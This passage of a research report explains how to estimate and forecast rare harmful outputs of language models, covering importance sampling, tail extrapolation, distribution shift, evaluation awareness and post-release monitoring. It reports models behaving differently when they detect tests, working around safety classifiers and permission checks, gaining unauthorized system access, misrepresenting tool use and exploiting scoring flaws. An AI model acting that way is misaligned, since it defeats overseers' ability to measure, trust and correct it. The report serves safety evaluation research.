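Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It could estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴ from 500 responses. The comparison excludes requests that produced nothing harmful in 10,000 ordinary responses, so it doesn't test the smallest estimates.

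The estimated elicitation probability for one request was 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 and zero for Qwen2.5-7B. The chatbot Grok-3 then reworded the request 25 times without trying to create a jailbreak. For the most harmful rewording, the estimates were 0.15% for Phi-4 and 14% for Qwen2.5-7B. A tiny elicitation probability for one wording therefore gives little assurance if users can choose their own.

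Other researchers change how they sample responses without building an unsafe model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses a random walk through complete responses. Each step cuts the current response, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The walk is biased toward responses with an unusual value of some measure, and reweighting then corrects for the bias. The paper demonstrates the method on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, estimating how often its text is very hard to read. A formula measures readability, so this test avoids the judge errors that complicate estimates of harm. Nazeri and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and colleagues that uses a trained predictor of harm to guide the sampling.

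### Estimates, bounds and extrapolations

These methods all produce a small number, but the numbers don't support the same claims:

| Method | Kind of result | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Independent-token importance sampling | unbiased estimate | 4 layers |
| Random-walk importance sampling | estimate that approaches the true value with more samples | 4 layers |
| Angell and colleagues | unbiased estimate, if the judge is right | about 14 billion parameters |
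| Dorman and colleagues | estimate that approaches the true value with more samples | 8 million parameters |
| Gaussian Logit Difference, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, splitting on activations | extrapolation | 4 layers |
| *SCARCE* | estimate that depends on calibration, with a limit on overestimates | 8 billion parameters |

An extrapolation may not approach the true value as the sample grows if its assumptions are wrong. Unlike everything in the table, the tree search by Nazeri and colleagues from the previous section proves a lower bound for one prompt.

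The methods that estimate failures over random prompts have been tested in the settings furthest from frontier models. Wu and Hilton's benchmark uses tiny models, prompts made of independent tokens, and failures that consist of one token. They point out that a developer could filter out a single unwanted token, and that the behaviors people fear involve long responses or actions in the outside world.

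Angell and colleagues' estimator is closer to practical use because it works on real chatbots and whole responses. It needs the model's weights, so a developer could apply it to its own frontier model, but most outside testers couldn't. They tested it on single messages to models that don't reason before they answer. They also give formulas for reasoning models and conversations, but long chains of reasoning make the importance weights harder to control, and conversations require a simulated user.

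To show that a model is safe enough, a developer needs an upper bound on the failure probability, and nothing in the table gives one. In the example of the tester with two triggers, half of the 100 draws came from the original distribution, and in a typical run none of those 50 failed. They are the only evidence about triggers that the search didn't find, and 50 draws without a failure rule out only failure rates above 5.8%. Importance sampling measured the known trigger with a millionth of the usual number of draws, but showing that the unknown ones cause failures in at most one in a million draws would still take about 3 million draws from the original distribution.

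## Can failures at deployment scale be forecast from a small test?

A failure that happens once in a million queries will almost never appear in a small test and will almost certainly appear in heavy use. If the failure probability is p, n queries bring n × p failures on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = one in a million:

| Queries | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
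|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

A developer who tests 1,000 prompts will probably see no failures. By the bound from the second section, that result is compatible with up to 30,000 failures in ten million queries. The estimators in the previous section address this problem by changing what they sample. In 2025, Jones and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic, instead used an ordinary test set and extrapolated from how close its prompts came to causing a failure.

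A single safe response gives little information about how likely a prompt is to elicit a harmful one. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time and one that works once in a billion tries will both usually fail on the first attempt, even though their elicitation probabilities differ by a factor of ten million. A tester can measure that difference by computing the probability that the model assigns to a specific harmful text, even if no harmful response appears in testing.

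### Three measures of deployment risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for n deployment prompts:

- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the n prompts.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is above a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance of at least one failure when the model gives one response to each prompt, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

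Chatbots A and B from the first section show how these differ. Chatbot A always fails on 1% of prompts, and chatbot B has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. Over 1,000 prompts, the values would almost certainly be:

| Measure | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 100% | 1% |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 50% | about 1% | 0% |
| Aggregate risk | 100% | 99.996% |

A developer who wants to find and block dangerous prompts would care about the first two measures. If a single harmful response would be a disaster, the third measure matters most, and it can be high even when no prompt reliably produces one.

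### Extending a straight line

All three measures depend on the riskiest prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. A test of 1,000 prompts gives a rough estimate of Q(1,000), but forecasting failures in a deployment of 100,000 prompts requires Q(100,000).

The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

**ψ = −ln(−ln p),**

which rises as p rises. It then assumes that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of prompts that score above ψ, falls along a straight line:

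**ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative.**

At the score that one prompt in n exceeds, S is 1/n, so ln S is −ln n. Solving for the score gives

**ψ = −(ln n + b) / a.**

The score therefore rises linearly with ln n, and −ln p shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold, because −ln p = e^(−ψ).

Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has 10⁻⁴. Between them, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so each tenfold step multiplies it by two thirds:

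| Prompt | −ln p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.22% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.09 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| Top 1 in 1 million | 2.73 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The forecast worst-query risk for 100,000 prompts is 1.7%. The same line gives a behavior frequency of about one prompt in 2.4 billion at a 50% threshold. Averaged over the whole curve, the failure probability per prompt is about 1.3 in a million, so the aggregate risk for 100,000 prompts is about 12%, much higher than the worst-query risk. About 90% of the expected failures come from the riskiest 1 in 1,000 prompts, and a test of 1,000 prompts would contain about one of those.

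Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. With 1,000 prompts, these scores range from roughly the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests covered 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts meant to draw out the answer. Jones and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

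A second set of tests looked for misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under about 100,000 different system prompts.

The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so 1 means a factor of ten and 2 means a factor of 100:

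| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better on all five. For worst-query risk in the misuse tests, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Jones and colleagues report 86% for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000. The line's forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false confidence.

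An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by an average, on the log scale, of at least a factor of about 2,500. Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 prompts cut the line's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude but barely improved the baseline's.

The small errors for misaligned actions are less impressive because many system prompts in the test set already made the model likely to choose the misaligned answer. On questions where no test prompt raised that probability above 50%, the forecasts were off by an average of 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the baseline. When Jones and colleagues averaged over random sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

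They also used the forecasts to plan a search for jailbreaks, choosing between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from a better one. The forecasts picked the right option in 63% of 223 settings, against 54% for always making the more common choice. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

### Why a tail may leave the line

The argument for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. By one of its theorems, if the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws settles into a stable shape as the sample grows, that shape is one of three kinds. Jones and colleagues assume it is a Gumbel distribution, one of the three, partly by analogy with the power laws that describe how models improve with more training.

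Even if that is right, the line may not be straight over the range being forecast. Maxima from a normal curve tend toward a Gumbel distribution, but the tail of a normal curve keeps bending. If the scores in the example followed a normal curve through the same two measured points, the top 1-in-100,000 prompt would have an elicitation probability of 0.7% instead of 1.7%. For the top prompt in a billion, the line gives 45% and the normal curve 14%. If the tail bent the other way, the line's forecast would be too low.

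A rare cluster of unusual prompts can cause a larger forecast error. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that works 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, and no curve fitted to the other prompts could reveal the cluster, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts will almost always stay at 1.7%. But 100,000 prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one, and the worst-query risk is then 90%. The cluster would also raise the failure probability from 1.3 to about 19 in a million.

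The misuse tests made such clusters less likely, since all the prompts for a question came from one model following one instruction. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast risk of the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60, although the second set was only eight times as large.

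Pernice and Aranguri point out in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026) that the slope of the line may also reflect the prompts more than the model, because each new data point in the forecast is a different prompt. A developer who writes a new set of test prompts should therefore expect a new slope.

### Ten noisy points

Even if the tail were perfectly straight, random variation among ten points would make the forecast imprecise. The best estimate of the slope from the top ten scores has a standard error of about a third of the slope. In the worked example, a slope one third too low or too high changes the forecast for 100,000 prompts from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%. For a billion prompts, the range is 16% to 70%.

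Schwarzer and Niekum also found that the usual way of assigning ranks tends to inflate the forecast. The highest-scoring prompt in a test is, on average, rarer on a log scale than its assigned rank implies, which tilts the line. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. This bias isn't a dependable safety margin, since a bend in the tail or a missing cluster can easily outweigh it.

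Fitting the line to more than ten points reduces noise but includes less extreme prompts, which may not lie on the same line. Jones and colleagues found that averaging forecasts over many random test sets halved the error for behavior frequency. A developer with only one test set would have to test more prompts to get a similar benefit.

Measuring elicitation probabilities by sampling adds another error. Suppose every prompt has a true elicitation probability of 1%, as with chatbot B, and a tester draws 100 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. By chance alone, the highest measured rate will be about 5% or 6%. A line fitted to the ten highest measured rates would then forecast even higher rates in deployment, even though the true worst-query risk is 1% at any scale.

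### Proxies for harm

Most of the misuse tests avoided sampling by using quantities that can be computed in one pass of the model. One was the probability of a single sentence of instructions, which leaves out the same instructions worded differently. Another was the probability of one key word, given the part of the sentence before it. The key word's probability is higher, but it corresponds to an attack only if the user can write the start of the model's response.

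In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts and counted those that contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, compared with a factor of 3 when the highest probability in the test set was used as the forecast. In cases where the worst deployment prompt exceeded 50% but no test prompt did, the forecast also exceeded 50% in 75% of them. This detection rate doesn't show how often the forecast exceeded 50% when the worst deployment prompt did not.

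The true values in this experiment came from the same kind of sampling as the forecasts, so comparing the two can't reveal the upward bias described above. Checking for key words is also a crude way to judge outputs, as the first section noted for "bleach", and some of the key words are everyday words such as "red", "flow" and "reverse".

### Changing the model, or extrapolating something else

Schwarzer and Niekum respond to bad forecasts by retraining the model so that its riskiest prompts fall on the line. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test and a large deployment, and penalize the model for the forecast's error. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and about 0.3% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the rest. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely.

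Without safeguards, this kind of training can make leaks more likely. In one run, the forecasts became more accurate, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore blocks updates that would raise a prompt's risk score. Training against a score can also teach a model to fail in ways the score doesn't detect, so they sampled 8,064 longer responses from a 4-billion-parameter version. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, and the retrained model leaked it in none.

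Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from a less safe version of the model instead. They blend the two models' token scores, measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request, and extend the trend to the original model. If compliance is 10% with a 60% share of the original and 1% with a 70% share, continuing that tenfold drop for every 10 points gives 0.001% for the original alone. On Qwen 3 4B, the method identified which requests would succeed at least once in 100,000 tries about as well as plain sampling, with up to 30 times fewer responses. The trend, a straight line on a log scale, is again an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere.

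Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling estimates for individual prompts to forecast the worst unseen prompt. The forecast worked well, but they used 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts to forecast the other 70%, so the deployment was only 2.3 times the size of the test. The set also consisted of 309 requests, each worded 25 ways, which makes an unexpectedly bad unseen prompt less likely if both parts contained wordings of the same request. Parulekar and Liu suggest that their estimators could also supply inputs for such forecasts.

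Other work forecasts how often attacks succeed when attackers keep retrying the same requests. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit a smooth curve, called a beta distribution, to the variation in success rates between requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline.

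Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, use a similar fit and explain why straight lines do badly on small samples. Suppose the share of requests that have failed on all k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.1/k^0.1. The second term starts small but dominates as k grows. A line through the values for 1 and 10 attempts predicts that 0.5% of requests will still have failed after 1,000 attempts, but the true figure is 5%. The beta fit assumes that every request eventually succeeds, so it will overestimate the risk if the model never answers some of them.

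### Forecasts before a release

OpenAI's published forecasts for its own releases rely on large samples rather than extrapolation. In the procedure described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last response, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often an automatic grader finds a problem. Across several GPT-5 models, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

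Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, report results for 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. The simulation was more accurate than assuming no change from the previous model for only 11 of the 20. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold error that Williams and colleagues attribute mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments.

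OpenAI says its method can't measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) also points out this limit. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

The developer could extrapolate from the simulation to larger scales. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three powers of ten. A billion queries is six powers of ten beyond a test of 1,000 prompts, but only three beyond a million replayed conversations. The developer would need elicitation probabilities for those conversations, which means drawing many responses to each one. Jones and colleagues suggest avoiding most of this sampling by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to rank among the riskiest. The result would still be a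 forecast rather than an upper bound, because a million conversations can also miss a rare cluster.

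## Does the evidence still hold when real inputs differ from the tested ones?

A forecast from a small test assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that developers can bring the two distributions closer by testing on prompts from beta users, but that this doesn't account for changes over time. A news event or a new group of users can change what people ask within days.

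### When the mix of prompts changes

Let D be the tested distribution, Q the new one, and f(x) the elicitation probability of prompt x. The failure probability under Q is

**Σ Q(x) · f(x) = Σ (Q(x) / D(x)) · D(x) · f(x).**

Wu and Hilton use the same identity for importance sampling, where the tester picks the second distribution. Here the users pick it. If no prompt becomes more than w times as likely as before, the ratio Q(x) / D(x) is never above w, so

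**failure probability under Q ≤ w × failure probability under D.**

A failure rate of 10⁻⁵ can therefore rise to 10⁻² when w is 1,000, but only if every prompt that causes a failure becomes 1,000 times as likely. If the shift in traffic is unrelated to the failures, the rate may barely change. But a developer who wants to guarantee a rate of 10⁻⁵ after any such shift has to show a rate of 10⁻⁸ before it, which takes about 300 million draws without a failure.

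Suppose 1% of the test prompts are in Spanish, and the share rises to 20% after the chatbot launches in Mexico. If the mix within each language stays the same, w is 20, and the 0.30% bound from 1,000 clean draws becomes 6%. The new bound is high because only about ten test prompts were in Spanish, so the model could be failing on up to 30% of Spanish prompts. Another 1,000 clean draws, taken from the new mix, would bring the bound back to 0.30%.

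Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated audit of about 4,100 sessions, most of them in English, which start from about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores partly reflect the choice of scenarios, and considers them useful mainly for comparing models. But a change in the mix of prompts can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one model fails on 1% of English prompts and 10% of Spanish ones, while another fails on 2% of both. The first model has the lower overall failure rate when 1% of prompts are in Spanish and the rest are in English (1.09% against 2%), but the higher rate when 20% are in Spanish (2.8% against 2%).

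Some real prompts may have had no chance of appearing in the test, such as questions about a product that didn't exist yet. No finite w covers these prompts. The tester can still choose a finite w, set aside all prompts that have become more than w times as likely, and assume the model fails on all of them. If these prompts make up a share δ of the new traffic, the failure probability is at most w × p + δ. With p = 10⁻⁵, w = 10 and δ = 1%, the bound is 1.01%, almost all of it from the prompts set aside.

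Another bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and Q give to any set of prompts:

**TV = ½ Σ |Q(x) − D(x)|**

**failure probability under Q ≤ failure probability under D + TV.**

If the distance between the tested and real input distributions is 2%, a failure rate of 5% can rise to at most 7%, which is a useful bound. But a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ can rise to 2.001%, about 2,000 times as high. Keeping that bound below 2 × 10⁻⁵ would require a distance under 10⁻⁵, which nobody can show for ordinary text.

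A tester can show that the total variation distance (TV) between test prompts and real ones is large by training a classifier to tell them apart. With equal numbers of each, a classifier's true accuracy can be at most ½ + TV/2, so a true accuracy of 60% implies a distance of at least 20%. An accuracy of 50% doesn't show that the distance is small, because another classifier might do better.

### When an attacker picks the prompt

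An attacker chooses prompts instead of drawing them at random. If one prompt in a billion causes a failure and the attacker sends only that one, w is a billion and the bound is useless. The risk then depends on the highest elicitation probability among the prompts the attacker can find, which an average over D doesn't limit. *SCARCE*, by Wang and colleagues, includes the fraction of users who are attackers, but a small fraction doesn't lower that probability, because each attacker still faces the same model.

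Attackers can also retry. If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent tries is

**1 − 0.999^10,000 = 99.995%.**

If each try has a 0.1% chance of eliciting the behavior, the chance of seeing it at least once passes 50% after 693 tries. To keep that chance below 1% over 10,000 tries, the chance per try would have to be about one in a million. Showing this for a single prompt takes about 3 million responses without the behavior.

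Limits on retries help, but an attacker with many accounts can get around them. If a service closes an account after 20 tries, each account has a 2% chance of success, and 150 accounts together have a 95% chance of at least one success.

This arithmetic assumes that every try has the same independent chance of success. Repeating a prompt gains nothing if the model always gives the same response. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer tries, but Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt. Developers can search for failures and train the model on them, but Wu and Hilton note that such training generally transfers poorly from one search method to another.

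### How much real traffic a proof covers

A proof that no prompt in a region S causes a failure holds regardless of how often each prompt arrives or who sends it. Traffic can shift within S, and an attacker can retry there forever without success. This applies only when the proof rules out failures entirely. If it shows that every elicitation probability in S is below 10%, an attacker with 50 tries could still succeed at least once with probability up to 99.5%.

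As in the first section, the overall failure probability can be as high as the share of prompts outside the region, which is now 1 − Q(S). The proof stays valid when traffic changes, but evaluators have to measure this share again.

A tester can combine the proof with a sample of the remaining traffic:

**failure probability = (1 − Q(S)) × (failure probability outside S).**

If 90% of prompts fall inside S, and 1,000 random prompts from outside it cause no failures, the overall failure probability is at most 10% × 0.30% = 0.03%. Without the proof, 1,000 random prompts from all traffic with no failures would give a bound of 0.30%, ten times as high. If the share of prompts inside S later falls to 60%, the 0.03% bound rises to 40% × 0.30% = 0.12%, provided the mix of prompts outside S stays the same.

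The share of real messages that the evidence covers is fairly easy to measure. The tester draws real messages at random and has a program check whether each one lies in a region with a finished proof or, for a smoothed model, within the certified radius of a tested prompt. This requires no judge and no response from the model. If 216 of 1,000 messages lie inside, the 95% interval for the share is about 19% to 24%. Casadio and colleagues found a similar share, 21.65%, for identity questions, but they tested generated rewordings, and messages from real users could give a very different figure.

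Long conversations tend to leave the region of inputs that an evaluation covers. If each message independently has a 90% chance of falling inside the region, only about 12% of 20-message conversations stay inside throughout. This estimate is optimistic because the model also reads its own earlier responses, which vary from run to run.

Tool outputs make this worse. A web page or an error log can add thousands of words that nobody could list in advance. If the region allows two changed words, a new headline on the page is enough to put the input outside it. In very long sessions, the software may also replace earlier text with a summary, which changes the model's input.

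Sampled tests have trouble here too. Anthropic lists long sessions and work with other AI agents among the blind spots of its audit.

### When a model recognizes a test

Real inputs can also differ from test inputs because they don't look like tests. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness". In the worst case, every test prompt contains a sign that no real prompt has, and the model fails only when that sign is absent. The total variation distance between the test and real distributions is then 100%, and the model will pass any number of tests.

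Anthropic measures evaluation awareness partly by looking at a model's internal activations. For Claude Mythos 5.2, an investigator model with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the activations linked a sense of being in a test to a concrete choice. The figures appear in the model's system card, as quoted by cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*:

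| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A model's written reasoning can leave out much of its awareness of being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic described the rates of this awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". In one audit of an early version of Mythos 5.1, the model spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it. Nobody in the conversation mentioned grading, but the output of a tool that translates activations into words described the exchange as a synthetic conversation under evaluation. The model behaved well, repeatedly encouraging the user to turn to friends and a therapist, but we don't know whether it would do the same for a real user.

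The 43% figure doesn't determine how much evaluation awareness distorts the results. Suppose an audit finds failures in 0.1% of transcripts, and awareness prevented every failure in 43% of them. If those transcripts would otherwise have failed as often as the rest, the undistorted rate is 0.1% / 0.57, or about 0.18%, so the correction is small. But if awareness is concentrated in the scenarios most likely to cause failures, the undistorted rate could be as high as 43.1%.

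There is some evidence of such concentration. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, the model mentioned testing mainly in scenarios that hinted at a test or were very extreme. In one extreme scenario, the model was supposed to believe that a misaligned AI had stolen it.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) reports that models sometimes comply more readily with harmful prompts when real consequences seem absent. Anthropic found examples in Mythos 5.1's transcripts, where the model's activations represented a scenario as a fake test of refusal and the model complied anyway.

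A model can mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

The objection that cheema raises is that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 barely estimates how awareness changes the model's behavior, in either direction or size. One way to find out is to run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that offers a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. One added line told the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior:

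| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took it with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A test labeled as a test would have understated the shortcut rate on this task by a factor of about five. The result comes from a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. The 34% doesn't measure how often this happens in real use, because the task was an artificial trap with or without the extra line.

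In peralice's wider set of such traps, Fable 5.2 took shortcuts about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 exploited real scoring flaws in an ordinary programming task. A low rate on obvious traps may therefore be poor evidence of how a model behaves in everyday work.

A test can also fail to measure ability if the model recognizes it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model identified the web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained that way is not evidence that the model can find information that is hard to locate.

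### Testing on real and replayed traffic

The obvious remedy is to test on inputs from real use. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarizes six recurring kinds of failure that Anthropic found by drawing on 886 real sessions from inside the company. For example, Mythos 5 skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Problems like these are easy to miss in handwritten scenarios because the writer has to think of them first.

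Even if the 886 sessions were a random sample, a kind of failure that never appeared in them could still occur in up to 0.34% of sessions, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's staff also probably use the model differently than customers do.

Anthropic starts audit sessions from real internal ones only sparingly, because relying on them too much could tune the audit to one situation. Another reason is that a transcript from an older model contains responses the new model might never have written, so the new model may be continuing from a position it wouldn't have reached in real use.

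The same problem affects OpenAI's replays, which keep everything in an old conversation except the last response. The replayed text is real, so it should contain fewer signs of a test than an invented scenario. But the user's next message was a reply to the old model, so each replay can test only one new response. It can't show how the conversation would have differed if the new model had also written the earlier responses. Replays of tasks with tools also depend on how accurately the tools are simulated, as the "calculator hacking" forecast showed.

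Replaying conversations from different months through the same model can help measure the effect of changing traffic. If the model fails 30 times in 100,000 conversations from January and 60 times in 100,000 from June, the change in traffic has roughly doubled the failure rate. The developer doesn't need to estimate w, but this method works only for failures common enough to count.

### Monitoring after release

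Monitoring samples the traffic a model actually receives, so there is no gap between test and use to correct for. A company can start by monitoring its own internal use. Anthropic did this and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and faulty permission checks, and occasionally launching other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. At a million responses a day, that could still mean up to 100 cases a day, not counting any that the monitoring missed.

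A monitor can easily miss something, as Anthropic's search for cybersecurity incidents shows. The first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and these contained the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered this set in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

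Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly logs from testing and training rather than customer conversations. A first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding four out of four shows only that the search catches at least 47% of such incidents, at 95% confidence. Even that bound assumes the known incidents are typical, and they may be the easiest to find.

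Monitoring can also take a long time to detect a rare failure. Suppose a chatbot has 100,000 conversations a day and fails in one of every 100,000. If the developer reviews a random 1% of conversations and the judge catches 60% of the failures it sees, the first detection takes 167 days on average, and the chatbot fails about once a day until then. Reviewing every conversation cuts the average to less than two days, but monitoring still detects a failure only after it has happened.

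A gradual release limits how many people a failure can reach before the developer notices. If the developer chooses the early users at random, their conversations also provide a sample for the next stage. Three million independent conversations without a failure would then support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate in the full release. If the early users are volunteers, the full release could have a different mix of prompts, and the developer would again need to know w. Even with random selection, attackers may wait until the model is available to everyone.

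## Which kind of coverage fits which deployment risk?

A developer choosing how to evaluate a model has to start from the risk and work back to the evidence. Five questions decide most of the choice:

- **Does someone choose inputs to cause a failure?** If so, a sampled rate gives much less assurance than a claim about every input in a region.
- **Does harm grow with the number of failures, or would one be a disaster?** If the harm adds up, an average rate is the right thing to measure.
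- **How many queries will the model receive?** This sets how low the failure probability has to be.
- **Can someone state the inputs and the failure formally?** Without a precise region and a precise property, there is nothing to prove.
- **Does the tester have access to the model's internals?** Bound propagation needs the weights and exact search needs token probabilities, while sampling needs only responses.

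The number of queries matters most when a single failure would be a disaster. Suppose a model will receive ten million queries. If the developer can accept 1,000 failures, the failure probability has to be at most one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 clean draws to show. If the developer wants a 99% chance of no failures, the probability has to be at most about one in a billion. Showing that takes about 3 billion clean draws, 300 times as many queries as the deployment itself. This ratio is the same for a deployment of any size.

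| Risk | Claim needed | Method | Present reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier misreads a wording on a known list | set-based, over the list | run every input | hundreds of thousands of inputs in minutes |
| A classifier misreads a close variant of a known sentence | set-based, over a region of embeddings | bound propagation, complete solvers | small classifiers; proved regions held 22% of reworded identity questions |
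| An attacker adds or replaces a few tokens | set-based, over all such edits | erase-and-check, smoothing | 20 tokens added at the end, or about 2 replaced |
| A model leaks a particular short text | bounds on one prompt's responses | exact search | responses of 16 to 32 tokens |
| Ordinary users get wrong answers | sample-based | random sample of real traffic | about 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 clean draws |
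| A rare failure appears at very large scale | sample-based, at a tiny rate | rare-event estimators, forecasts | estimates, but no upper bound |
| An attacker needs to succeed only once | set-based, over everything the attacker could send | none | partial evidence from several methods |

### A detector for the robot question

The robot-question detector is unusually well suited to proof because it is small and its answers don't vary between runs. Checking all 390,625 wordings on the list at 1,000 sentences a second takes six and a half minutes.

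Users will also ask in ways that aren't on the list. Casadio and colleagues found that their proved regions contained about 22% of reworded identity questions. If the same share holds for real users, and the detector makes no mistakes on 3,000 random questions from outside those regions, the failure probability outside them is at most 0.1% and the overall bound is 78% × 0.1% = 0.078%. With 5,000 identity questions a day, the detector could miss about four daily, compared with five for the same sample size without the proof.

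The proof therefore barely improves the average. It is valuable because it gives certainty inside the proved regions. Satisfying a law that requires 100% accuracy would take the same certainty for the other 78%.

The requirement could be easier to meet if the website opened every conversation with a notice that the user is talking to a bot. The disclosure would then no longer depend on how the user words a question, and a developer could check the few lines of code that display the notice much more easily than a classifier. The chatbot could still deny being a bot later, so the detector would remain useful.

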